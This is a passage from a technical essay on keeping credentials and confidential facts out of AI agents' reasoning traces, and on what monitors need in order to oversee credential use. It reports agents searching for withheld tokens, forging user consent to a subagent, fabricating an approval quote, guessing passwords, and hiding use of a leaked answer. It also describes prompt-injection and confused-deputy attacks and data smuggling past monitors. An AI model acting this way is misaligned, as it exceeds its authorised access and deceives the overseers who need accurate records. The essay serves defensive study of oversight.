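Felten's remedy is to mix a secret into the text before hashing it and to protect that secret, because an attacker who doesn't have it can't test guesses. Xia and Park compute their session identifiers this way. But the label still means nothing to a human reader, and Felten saw little point in showing an employee a hashed number at all. The label is also the same wherever the value appears, so people can use it for tracking as long as the secret doesn't change. The FTC's staff describe a case in which the agency alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook hashed email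 addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

### One trace in three versions

Suppose the pharmacy's agent has two keys to its payment service. The staging key works on a test copy of the shop that takes no real payments, and the production key charges real cards. The operator has told the agent to test the new checkout page with the staging key, but that key has expired. The logging system blanks out keys in the agent's commands, so the trace is the only record of which key the agent used.

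| The agent writes | Trace |
|---|---|
| Values | "I need a test payment before this goes live. The service says t4vT9qLx2 has expired. w8mKe3RwZ still works, so I'll run the test with that." |
| Handles | "I need a test payment before this goes live. The service says PAY_KEY_STAGING has expired. PAY_KEY_PROD still works, so I'll run the test with that." |
| No mention of the keys | "I need a test payment before this goes live. The first attempt failed, so I'll run the test again." |

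What the readers learn depends on what else they know:

| Reader | From the values | From the handles | With no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor that sees only the trace and the commands | Two keys, and that the agent switched from one to the other | That the agent is about to run a test with the production key | That the agent is repeating a failed test |
| The pharmacy's payments engineer, who may look up both keys | That the agent used the production key, after looking up the strings | The same, at once | Nothing about which key it used, without checking the payment service's records |
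| A contractor who looks after the log archive | A working key that charges real cards | That the pharmacy has separate staging and production keys | That a test failed |

Referring to a secret by handle can make an agent's reasoning trace easier to oversee as well as more secure. A monitor that sees PAY_KEY_PROD can tell that the agent is about to charge a real card, which it couldn't tell from the value w8mKe3RwZ. This works only because a developer chose an informative name. If the handle were KEY_2, the monitor would need to look it up.

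The second and third traces both keep the keys secret, but only the third leaves out the agent's switch to the production key. The third trace might be an innocent summary or an attempt to hide a forbidden step, and the monitor cannot distinguish between them.

### Asking about a value without reading it

A handle alone isn't enough when the agent's next step depends on a secret's value. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, shows how an agent can get the answer it needs without reading the value. It stores data in named variables and lets the agent send a question about a variable to a second, isolated model. The second model has no tools, and software can force its reply into a format the agent specifies.

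In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The agent asks the isolated model whether the emails contain a request and gets back only a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, the agent asks for the details, which go into a new variable. It then passes that variable to the calendar by name and so creates the event without seeing the date.

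Costa and colleagues rank answer formats by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from k options at most log₂ k bits, and free text has no fixed limit. *SPA* (2026) uses a similar helper and tells it to report when it can't complete the task. Adding "can't tell" to yes and no raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. For a password or key, the helper can be an ordinary program that compares strings, so the secret isn't sent to another model.

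If the answer is yes with probability p, it discloses on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when yes and no are equally likely. But the figure is an average, so an unexpected answer can disclose much more. The bits also add up. Fourteen well-chosen questions are enough to find any four-digit PIN, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000, and thirty will find any nine-digit number. The labels that FIDES attaches to data don't prevent this, since combining two yes-or-no answers produces another label of the yes-or-no type. An operator who relies on such questions to protect a secret therefore has to limit how many the agent may ask.

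FIDES was built mainly to stop prompt injection, so Costa and colleagues tested it by hiding data that an attacker might have written rather than confidential data. They left out the forced answer formats because most of the test tasks didn't need them. Their results therefore don't show how well agents manage with yes-or-no questions about secrets.

When an agent that has already read a secret writes a fact about it in its trace, such as "DB_PASSWORD has fewer than 16 characters", the trace's readers learn exactly what they would have learned from a tool that reported the same fact.

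### Hard cases

#### Two keys that may be identical

Suppose test payments at the pharmacy keep charging real cards, and the agent suspects that somebody pasted the production key into the staging slot. The agent can't check this from the handles, because they name the two roles and not the strings. A tool can compare the strings and report whether they match. To most readers, a match reveals only that the pharmacy made a mistake, but a developer who is entitled to only the staging key learns that it is also the production key. Such mistakes are rare, so the tool's answer discloses well under one bit on average, even though a match gives this developer the entire production key.

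SlotGuard would reveal the match automatically, because it replaces every occurrence of a key with the same made-up value. This helps the agent find the fault, but it also lets anyone who reads the transcript see that the two keys match.

#### A stray newline

A key copied from a file may end with an invisible line break that makes the payment service reject it. The agent could ask whether PAY_KEY_PROD begins or ends with white space, and the answer would reveal nothing about the rest of the key. Often the agent doesn't need to ask, because it can tell the tool to strip any white space from the ends of the key before using it, which does no harm if there isn't any. The task is then data-independent, and the trace needs only the handle. The same approach works for an @ sign in a database password, because a tool can escape special characters whether or not the password contains any.

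#### A password length rule

Suppose the database provider starts to require passwords of at least 16 characters. DB_PASSWORD is plum-Tractor-58, which has 15, so an agent that asks whether it is long enough learns that it isn't. If an attacker had thought every length from 8 to 23 equally likely, this answer would disclose one bit, while the exact length would disclose four. The bigger danger may be that the trace now identifies a password worth attacking. An agent with permission to change the password can avoid the question by generating a new password of the right length and storing it under the same handle.

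#### An age check

Suppose the pharmacy sells a product only to adults and has the customer's date of birth. The agent needs to know whether she is at least 18, and a tool can work that out from the date. If she is equally likely to have been born on any day in the last 90 years, the date contains about 15 bits of information. An answer of "yes", which has a probability of 0.8, discloses 0.3 bits, and a "no" discloses 2.3 bits. Writing her age in years would disclose about 6.5 bits.

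But if the agent repeats the age check every day and records the answers, anyone who reads the log can learn the customer's exact date of birth from the day the answer changes from no to yes. The agent should therefore record that it checked her age for a particular order, and a tool that answers such questions should limit how often it does so.

#### A reserve price

Suppose the pharmacy has the agent sell an old delivery van and has set a reserve price, the lowest it will accept. To decide whether it can accept an offer, the agent only needs to ask whether the offer is at least RESERVE_PRICE. But a yes or no isn't enough for bargaining, because whether to reduce the asking price by $100 or $1,000 depends on how far the current offer is from the reserve. The agent could have a separate tool calculate its counter-offers, but then the tool would be doing the part of the bargaining that requires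 the number.

The buyer can learn about the reserve price from the agent's behaviour even if the trace contains only handles. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system, which blocks direct copying of data but not inferences from the agent's actions. If there are 64 plausible reserve prices and the agent truthfully answers whether it would accept a given amount, a buyer can find the reserve in six questions, provided that asking doesn't commit them to buy. Preventing this takes a good bargaining strategy, because a handle only hides the price from people who read the trace.

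#### A diagnosis that changes the advice

A helper could answer the customer's question about the painkiller by reading her note and choosing between "safe", "not safe" and "ask the pharmacist". This would disclose at most 1.6 bits to the agent and its readers, although "not safe" would also suggest that she takes something that conflicts with that painkiller. If she then asks what she can take instead, how much, and which warning signs to look out for, a short list of answers won't be enough, because whoever advises her has to know about the warfarin.

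Replacing the medicine with a false one would be worse than leaving it out. Liu and colleagues took 384 prompts, each with five sensitive statements, and either removed a statement or replaced it with an invented one. A scoring model then rated the replies. When the prompt asked the model to carry out a task, removing a health detail raised the score by only 0.19 points on average. Replacing it scored 14.04 points lower than removing it, because models based their solutions on the wrong illness. But when users wanted personal support, removing health details lowered the score by 5.78 points, and replacing them scored 1.64 points higher than removing them. The scores reflect another model's judgment of the replies, not the safety of the medical advice, but advice based on an invented illness is plainly dangerous.

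*Say Something Else* tested vaguer wording, such as "a blood thinner" for warfarin, in 792 scenarios where the agent's correspondent could ask follow-up questions. Vague wording was often no better than no protection on either privacy or usefulness, and worse on at least one. Vague answers seemed suspicious and invited further questions. Nobody can question a stored trace, so the result may not apply there. Pseudonyms did best overall, but their lead narrowed when the sensitive detail was inseparable from the request, as when someone asks what she can take with warfarin.

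### A rule of thumb

An agent should write only the handle when its next step doesn't depend on the value. That covers most uses of passwords and keys, including many that seem to require looking at the value, such as removing a stray newline. If the step depends on the value, the agent should ask the narrowest question about the value that determines the step, and write the answer next to the handle. It should write out the content only if choosing from a short list of possible answers would not be enough, and then only as much as the step requires.

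The rule needs care with secrets that have few possible values, such as PINs, dates of birth and reserve prices, because a handful of answers about such a secret can reveal it completely. If the handle's name is itself confidential, the agent should use a neutral label that entitled readers can look up. The hardest exception is a secret that the agent has to reason about in writing when some readers of the trace are not allowed to know it. The operator then has to keep those readers away from the trace or give the work to someone else. At the pharmacy, the agent can write "CUSTOMER_NOTE_1 needs the pharmacist" and leave the advice about warfarin to a person who is allowed to read the note.

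## Keeping the value outside the model altogether

An operator can avoid the choice between values and handles by never giving the model a credential's value. An agent needs a password only when it logs in, and a broker, which is software outside the model, can supply it then. The agent names the credential, and the broker inserts the value and carries out the action.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of how the company secures its agent workflows, says the designers wanted from the beginning to give agents "zero access to secrets". OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers to keep other companies' credentials out of the agent's environment and to use a broker where possible. It adds that storing a secret in a secrets manager doesn't help if the operator copies it into that environment, because code the agent writes can read it there.

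Many operators still leave credentials within reach of an agent's tools. According to Chen and colleagues, skills often run directly on the user's computer, where they can read whatever the user's own programs can, including configuration files that contain passwords. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of Model Context Protocol servers which found that 53% rely on static keys or tokens, which usually work for anyone who holds them.

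An agent that can read a credentials file may send it to a stranger. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the contents of a credentials file to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had little reason to suspect an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network addresses the agent can reach would have helped.

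### From reference to password

The guide from AWS shows how a broker can work in practice. If the pharmacy kept its database password in AWS Secrets Manager, the agent could refer to it as

`{{resolve:secretsmanager:pharmacy/customer-db:SecretString:password}}`

and the login would go as follows:

1. The agent writes the database command with this reference in place of the password, and puts the name of a wrapper program, asm-exec, in front of it.
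2. The wrapper finds the reference and fetches the password, either from an AWS program on the same computer or from AWS's servers.
3. The wrapper starts the database program as a separate process, called a child process, and passes it the command with the real password filled in.
4. The database program logs in and widens the column, and its output goes back to the agent.

The agent learns this syntax from written instructions. If it still tries to fetch the password directly, a hook, which is a check that runs before each tool call, blocks the call and returns an instruction to use a reference.

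AWS calls this a "best-effort defense, not a security boundary", and the design has some gaps. The password appears in the child process's arguments, so a command that lists running programs could display it, as happened in the log audit Xia and Park describe. A command that prints its own arguments could also return the password to the agent. The computer still has permission to fetch the secret, so the agent could get it by any route the hook doesn't recognise.

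Other designs put more distance between the agent and the value. Docker runs a proxy outside the agent's sandbox (the closed environment where its code runs). The proxy adds the real credential to outgoing requests, and the agent sees only a stand-in such as "proxy-managed". GitHub keeps the credentials for an agent's tools in a separate container that the agent can't open. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and deletes them before the agent starts. This approach is simple and strict, but it wouldn't suit the pharmacy's agent, which has to log in halfway through its work.

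Isolation also makes agents less useful. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and much of the file system, and GitHub calls the conflict between security and utility fundamental. It compromises by letting the agent read most of the host computer's files while covering selected folders with empty ones.

### Tests of two brokers

In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker that hides a credential from an agent and controls what the agent may do with it. The agent first asks for a permit for a particular kind of action. For a web request, the permit fixes the method, host, path and form of the message. When the agent uses the permit, the broker checks that it belongs to the current session, hasn't expired and hasn't exceeded its quota. The broker then adds the key, sends the request, removes any credentials from the reply and records the event. It also runs commands for the agent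 on remote servers over SSH, the standard method for secure remote login, using approved templates.

The researchers compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent the credential directly. They used scripted prompts to ask each system to do a legitimate job, reveal the credential, or use it somewhere it wasn't allowed.

| Outcome | Both systems with direct access | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed the key for web requests | 100% | 0% |
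| Revealed the SSH key | 0% | 0% |
| Used a credential without authorisation | 0% | 0% |
| Completed legitimate requests | 100% | 100% |

The confidence intervals imply about 100 trials of each kind. The systems differ only in the first row, where CapSeal kept the web key secret and the others always revealed it. The experiment can't show whether CapSeal's permits prevent unauthorised use, because the other systems didn't allow any either. The perfect completion rate is reassuring about simple requests, though each protocol had only one legitimate scenario.

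In a separate speed test, CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. These delays are negligible for an agent that takes seconds to decide on its next step. The security claims assume that the attacker doesn't control the computer running the broker, since someone with full control could read the keys from its memory.

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial broker sold by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran the tests in the company's own account on the platform. An agent using the vault names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests to that connector's address.

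The vault passed all 16 of the researchers' checks. Code in the sandbox could make an authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers found no credential in its environment variables, in 12 places where programs commonly store one, or in the request the code prepared. They also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. The successful GitHub request is a useful control because a sandbox with no network access would also have passed the secrecy checks.

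One connector didn't work because the vault put the key in a header, but the provider expected it in the web address and rejected the request. The failure exposed nothing, but an operator would still have had to find and fix the fault.

The vendor's sixteen checks show only that the product can work, and the researchers call the study small and purposive. They didn't test what happens if a website redirects a request elsewhere or if an attacker takes over an approved destination. They also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the rating for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the vendor's own judgments, but the small second reduction is hard to dispute because hiding a key doesn't reduce the permissions it grants.

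### Giving away a secret without writing it

The best argument for a broker is that a model can reveal a secret without writing it out. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, put a random number in the context of eight closed models and told them to keep it secret. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. But the number affected their replies to ordinary, unrelated requests often enough for the researchers to work it out from them.

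They recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6, where a guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. The best result for eight-digit numbers was 41% of the digits, compared with 10% by guessing. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more.

According to the researchers, a model told to protect a value avoids it even where it would otherwise turn up by chance, and this avoidance reveals information about the value. That would explain why firmer instructions can backfire. The researchers recovered about 5% of the digits from Claude Opus 4.6, no better than guessing, when it was given a terse instruction to keep the number secret, and 64% when the instruction was long and emphatic.

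This is a serious problem for any approach that relies on the model's discretion. An agent that always writes DB_PASSWORD in its trace has still read the password, and a filter that searches the trace will find nothing to remove. With a broker, if nothing in the context depends on the value X, then nothing the model writes can depend on it either:

P(X = x | everything the model writes) = P(X = x).

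No instruction or training method offers a comparable guarantee. The equation holds only if tool results are also independent of the value, so it would fail if a broker let the password appear in an error message.

It is less clear how much this kind of leak threatens ordinary passwords and keys. The numbers were short and random, the researchers knew their length, and the instructions singled them out for protection. The researchers couldn't recover other numbers in the context that the model hadn't been told to protect. So the danger is clear for a PIN that the operator tells the model to guard, but much more speculative for a 32-character key.

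The effect extends beyond numbers. Fairoze and colleagues could tell, better than chance, whether a model's context included a particular fact about a user, such as a health condition, even when the reply never mentioned it. They tested this on only one user's profile. A broker can't help when the assistant needs that fact to do its job.

### Misusing a credential without stealing it

Suppose someone hides an instruction in an order note at the pharmacy, telling the agent to delete last month's orders. The agent writes a command with a reference to the database password, the broker fills in the value, and the database accepts the login, so the attacker has used the password without stealing it.

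Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it holds authority from one party and someone else tricks it into using that authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and acts on it. It can check who is calling, but it has no way to detect that the request came from the email.

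*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes the same problem on shared scientific computers. An agent diagnosing a failed job might follow instructions planted in a log and read files from another of the user's projects. The computer permits this because the user belongs to both projects. The position paper doesn't measure how often this happens. The harm can also be hard to spot afterwards because, as Anthropic points out, the log records only a successful, authorised call.

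Anthropic also describes an attack that worked without the user's credentials. A malicious file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key to Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic, which the product must be able to reach. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

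A broker can prevent some misuse if it also narrows what each credential allows. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested one that issues short-lived tokens whose permissions can shrink but never grow as one agent hands work to another. Token theft and a confused-deputy attack both succeeded under the default setup, but the broker blocked them. In the invoice example, the finance agent would have received a read-only token.

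Narrow permissions don't help when the harmful action falls within the task. If the pharmacy's agent has permission to alter the orders table, it can widen the wrong column or shorten one that customers need. GitHub therefore holds an agent's changes in a queue until the agent has finished, then checks their type, number and content before they take effect. An operator can, for instance, limit a run to three pull requests (proposed code changes). This would stop an agent from flooding a project with them, but it doesn't ensure that any one of them is a good idea.

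### Agents and deceptive requests

Agents are often bad at judging who should receive a secret. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models account details for invented banks, shops and other services, then sent the models to real and fraudulent login pages. In the directed setting, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in. In the autonomous setting, the agent only had to sort an inbox, where one message asked for account details. The researchers counted what the agents submitted, not what they said they had done.

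| Model | Leaked, directed | Acted on genuine requests, directed | Leaked, autonomous | Acted on genuine requests, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31% | 93% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 86% | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | Over 99% | 9% | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 88% | 14% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 50% | 91% | 20% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 97% | 40% | 56% |

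The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked in 77% of the directed cases. Claude Opus 4.8 ignored nearly nine in ten genuine requests in the autonomous setting, which makes its apparently strong safety there less impressive.

These agents could read the passwords, so the experiment shows what happens without a broker. A broker that ties each credential to its service's address would not send a password to a misspelled domain, however convincing the page looked to the agent. The AWS wrapper doesn't prevent this, because it inserts the password into any command the agent writes, including one that sends it to the wrong address.

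The broker would also have to check that the connection is encrypted, because the most effective deception for nearly every model was an unencrypted page at the correct address. In the directed setting, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 91% of these cases, compared with 9% when the address contained a misspelling. After signing in, agents also filled in pages that asked for identity and financial details, which a password broker wouldn't hold.

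Some ways of helping agents check addresses made them both safer and more useful. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the official domain and told the agent to compare it with the link, GPT-5-mini's leak rate in the directed setting fell from 72% to 22%, and the share of genuine requests it acted on rose by 23 percentage points. Telling agents to release information only to trusted destinations had mixed results in the autonomous setting. GPT-5.6-luna improved on both measures, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell by 10.5 points but the share of genuine requests it acted on fell by 56 points.

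Even agents that avoided the fraudulent page seldom finished the task. In a third setting, the user had a real matter to deal with, such as a bill, and the agent could find the service's real address elsewhere. Models signed in at that address without leaking anything in 0% to 28% of cases. GPT-5-mini did best, and it succeeded more than twice as often when the account record contained the full address as when it had to find the domain in an old email. A broker that stores the correct address with each credential might therefore improve completion as well as security.

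### Secrets that bypass the broker

A broker protects only the credentials that someone has put in it. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), a collection of sessions with a security agent, shows users pasting whole configuration files, keys and login tokens into their prompts. Some pasted captured web requests that still contained the authorisation token. The model reads a token pasted this way before a broker could store it.

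One pasted secret can produce many copies. In the developer's logs searched for *Soei*, 208 of the strings that looked like credentials were almost certainly real tokens, but only five were distinct, so each appeared about 42 times on average. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking anything that looks like a credential before it reaches the model and offering the user a connector instead. That should catch keys with a recognisable format, but it would probably miss a string like plum-Tractor-58.

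Agents also find credentials in files. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117 still worked. An agent asked to tidy one of these files will read the key along with everything else. An agent that works through a browser will likewise see a new key when a service displays it on the screen for the user to copy.

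Confidential facts are even harder to keep outside the model, because the agent may need to think about them. For example, an agent checking whether someone may change a workspace's settings has to know that person's level of access, and a broker could withhold it only by doing the check itself. *AgentTell* (2026) examined whether browser agents give away facts from an earlier task through their later behaviour. The average leakage score was 70.7 when the earlier task required the fact and 32.0 when it didn't.

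In the same study, agents recorded the fact in memory in 93% of sessions where the task required it and in 26% where it didn't. Once they had recorded it, they leaked it more than 80% of the time, whether or not the task required it. This doesn't prove that the notes caused the leaks, but it is a good reason not to write down a fact that the task doesn't need.

### What is left to the model's habits

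An operator who can use a broker for a credential should do so. If the model never receives a key, keeping that key secret doesn't depend on the model's habits, and the broker adds negligible delay. For the pharmacy, a broker keeps the database password and the payment keys from the model, provided that nobody pastes them into a prompt or leaves them in a file the agent reads.

How the model writes matters for any value that gets past the broker. If a user pastes a key, the agent should immediately give it a handle and use only the handle after that, so that the key appears once instead of 42 times. It should also suggest that the user replace the key, since the original is still in the transcript. A broker can do little about the customer's note about warfarin, so the agent has to decide for itself how much to write.

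The agent also has to be open about the credentials it uses through a broker. Some brokers add a key automatically based on the destination, so the agent can use it without mentioning it in the trace. The broker's log will record that the agent used the payment key at 3:14, but not whether it was testing the checkout page or following an instruction hidden in a customer's note. Li observes that nobody can reconstruct an action's purpose from access logs unless the agent or the software around it recorded that purpose at the time.

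## What an overseer needs to read about a secret

To judge whether the pharmacy's agent should have used the production payment key, a monitor needs to see what the agent did with the key and why. It rarely needs the key's value, w8mKe3RwZ. Replacing values with handles therefore does little to weaken oversight, provided the handles preserve the information about what the agent did and why. In a few situations, the monitor does need the value, or at least a program that can check it.

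### Five facts about each use

A monitor can recognise most misuse of a secret from five facts: which secret the agent used, how the agent got it, who authorised its use, what the agent used it for, and where the agent sent the secret or the data it unlocked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a typical case from a simulation that replayed employees' past coding tasks with a new model. A user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent looked in a running service's settings, found the service's secret token for Slack, a workplace messaging system, and used it to read messages as the service. Nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed the agent to take the token. This description shows what the agent did wrong without including any part of the token.

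The pharmacy's agent could record the same facts about its test payment:

| Fact | What the agent might write | Where a monitor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which secret | "I'll use PAY_KEY_PROD." | The broker's log |
| How the agent got it | "I found it in the deployment settings." | The record of tool calls |
| On whose authority | "The operator approved only PAY_KEY_STAGING." | The operator's messages |
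| For what purpose | "I want one test payment before launch." | Usually nowhere else |
| Sent where | "The request goes to the payment service." | The network log |

If the agent writes only "I'll run the test again", the trace omits all five facts. A monitor can recover the first two and the last from good logs. It can also look for permission in the operator's messages, but it can't tell from them whether the agent believed it had permission. The purpose may not be recorded anywhere.

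*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a test based on what a person can follow. The paper states that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the trace must contain the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read. An informative handle meets this condition, but a random key does so only if the monitor can look it up.

### Measuring what a monitor loses

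*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) shows that a monitor's success in detecting a property depends on I(Z; O | X), the information that the trace Z carries about the agent's output O beyond what the prompt X already reveals.

We can use the same notation to express the cost of handles. Let Y be whether the agent misused a secret, and let H be the trace after software has replaced every value with its handle. Then

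I(Y; Z | X) = I(Y; H | X) + I(Y; Z | H, X).

The left side is all the information the original trace gives about misuse. The first term on the right is the information that remains after handles replace the values, and the second is the information the monitor loses. The loss is zero if the values give no further clue to whether the agent misbehaved once someone has read the handles.

This describes an ideal monitor that extracts all the information in a trace. Real monitors extract less, and the paper analyses the difference separately.

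To score real monitors, researchers often multiply two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of good runs that it leaves alone. Their product is the square of their geometric mean, hence its name:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent misuses a key in 50 of 1,000 runs. A monitor flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 good runs. Its TPR is 0.8 and its TNR is 0.9, so its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If switching to handles made it miss five more bad runs, the score would fall to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 95% of runs but would score zero, as would one that flagged every run. Flagging runs at random scores at most 0.25.

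The score doesn't account for how common misuse is, so a monitor with a good score can still raise far more false alarms than real ones. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks. If those were the only real cases, a monitor with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9 would catch about 27 of them and raise some 5,400 false alarms. Reviewers would have to examine about 200 flags for every real case they found, which matters when deciding whether each flag should give a reviewer access to secrets.

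### What reading the trace adds

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI measured how much monitors gain from reading an agent's trace as well as watching its actions. The study used 13 evaluations with 24 environments. Some evaluations changed the agent's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions and had the monitor identify which steps the agent had taken. A third group had the monitor predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent had cheated on a coding task.

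Monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. They also gained more from extra time to reason. OpenAI found the same advantage when it ran the evaluations on GPT-6 Astra with a newer monitor, although Astra's traces reveal less than its predecessor's.

How much the trace helps depends on the misbehaviour. Highly destructive actions are usually incriminating on their own. When researchers told Astra to attack a decoy server, a monitor that saw both the trace and the actions caught every successful attack, even though some of the attacks came with no written reasoning. The trace matters more when a deliberate act looks like an honest mistake. The payment service's records would look the same whether the pharmacy's agent chose the production key knowingly or mixed up two settings.

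*Monitoring Monitorability* also tested asking the agent follow-up questions about its work, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This generally improved monitoring, especially when the agent had reasoned little the first time. It helped less when the monitor saw only the agent's answer without the reasoning behind it. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary, but the method would suit secrets well, because a monitor could ask who approved the use of PAY_KEY_PROD without knowing the key.

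These experiments show that reading the whole trace helps. They didn't compare traces containing values with traces containing handles, so the case for handles rests partly on what revealed agents' behavior in actual incidents.

### Agents that exceeded their access

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In several, the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it, including some for messaging services and source control.

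In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model reported that it didn't have the credentials to sign it, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched files and running processes for tokens, and finally tried to extract them from a program's memory. The search went wrong before the model had found a token, and a monitor could recognise the problem from what the model was looking for and where, without seeing a token itself.

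It was harder to tell what the model thought of its own behaviour. Anthropic used tools that interpret a model's internal activity and found signs that the model represented the search as a security risk, but no clear evidence that it knew the search was wrong. In other incidents, Anthropic used the same tools to find signs of rule-breaking and concealment that the written reasoning left ambiguous. A trace can therefore contain all five facts without showing whether the agent understood their significance.

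Agents seem to get their authority wrong, or misstate it, more often than any other fact. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a user who told Fable 5.1 simply to "post" a code review. Fable passed the job to a subagent, an agent working under it, which refused to act without a direct order from the user. Fable noted in its reasoning that the subagent had refused because "a peer's message isn't consent". It then started a new subagent with a message that it presented as the user's, giving the user's name. In another session, where a deletion required the user's explicit approval, Fable supplied a quotation that the user had never written.

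Anthropic found that Fable worked around safety checks this way in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and another safeguard blocked the false order to the subagent. But a monitor that read only the new subagent's trace would have seen what looked like a genuine instruction, because only Fable's reasoning revealed the deception. An agent should therefore identify the message that gave it permission, so that a monitor can check whether the message exists and who wrote it.

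The UK's AI Security Institute saw a related problem in GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra asked the user's permission for certain actions in 81% of the runs examined, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its trace showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A log containing only the request, the reply and the action could easily make it look as if the user had approved.

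Agents also use credentials that nobody has given them in any form. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks gave the model a login screen but no password, which rewarded guessing. In a follow-up test on similar tasks, every production Claude model always tried to log in by guessing. Anthropic says it has removed the affected tasks from future training runs.

Replacing a password with a handle can hide that the agent guessed it. If the agent writes "I'll log in with ADMIN_PASSWORD", a reader will assume that somebody issued the password. The agent should write that it is guessing, because how it got the password reveals the misuse.

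Model improvements haven't reduced all of these problems. In OpenAI's simulation, the share of tasks with a less serious flag fell from 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% for GPT-6 Astra, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, so the counts depend on what the models wrote.

### When the value matters

It would be wrong to conclude from these cases that a monitor never needs a secret's value. There are at least three exceptions.

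#### A mislabelled handle

The pharmacy's agent might write PAY_KEY_STAGING in its trace but put the production key in its command. It could do this by mistake or to deceive the monitor, and the trace would look harmless either way. Catching it requires comparing the key in the command with the key registered as PAY_KEY_STAGING.

A broker prevents this mismatch because the agent can use a key only by naming it, and the broker's log records that name. But if an employee has pasted the production key into the staging slot, the trace and the log will match and both will be misleading.

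#### A value sent out in altered form

In one OpenAI test, agents had a covert task of smuggling a company's confidential quarterly figures out in a conference recap. GPT-6 Astra usually put the figures in a conspicuous encoded form, which a monitor could find suspicious without knowing the figures themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol disguised them more subtly, and a monitor that saw only its actions caught it less often. OpenAI notes that Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding the figures, not because it tried less hard.

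A monitor that has the figures can look for traces of them in an innocent-looking document. If it has only the handle Q1_FIGURES, it can detect the leak only if the disguise itself looks odd.

#### A confidential fact that drives the decision

Anthropic told an early version of Mythos Preview not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

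Here the written reasoning revealed that the model had used the leaked answer, and it would have done so even with LEAKED_ANSWER in place of the number. If the reasoning hadn't mentioned the leak, the best evidence would have been that the number the model submitted matched the one in the search results. To notice the match, a monitor would need both numbers or a program that could compare them.

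The same difficulty arises when an agent gives a confidential fact as its reason. If the pharmacy's agent writes "This offer is below RESERVE_PRICE, so I'll decline it", a monitor can see the rule the agent claims to have applied, but without the price it can't tell whether the agent applied the rule correctly or turned down a good offer.

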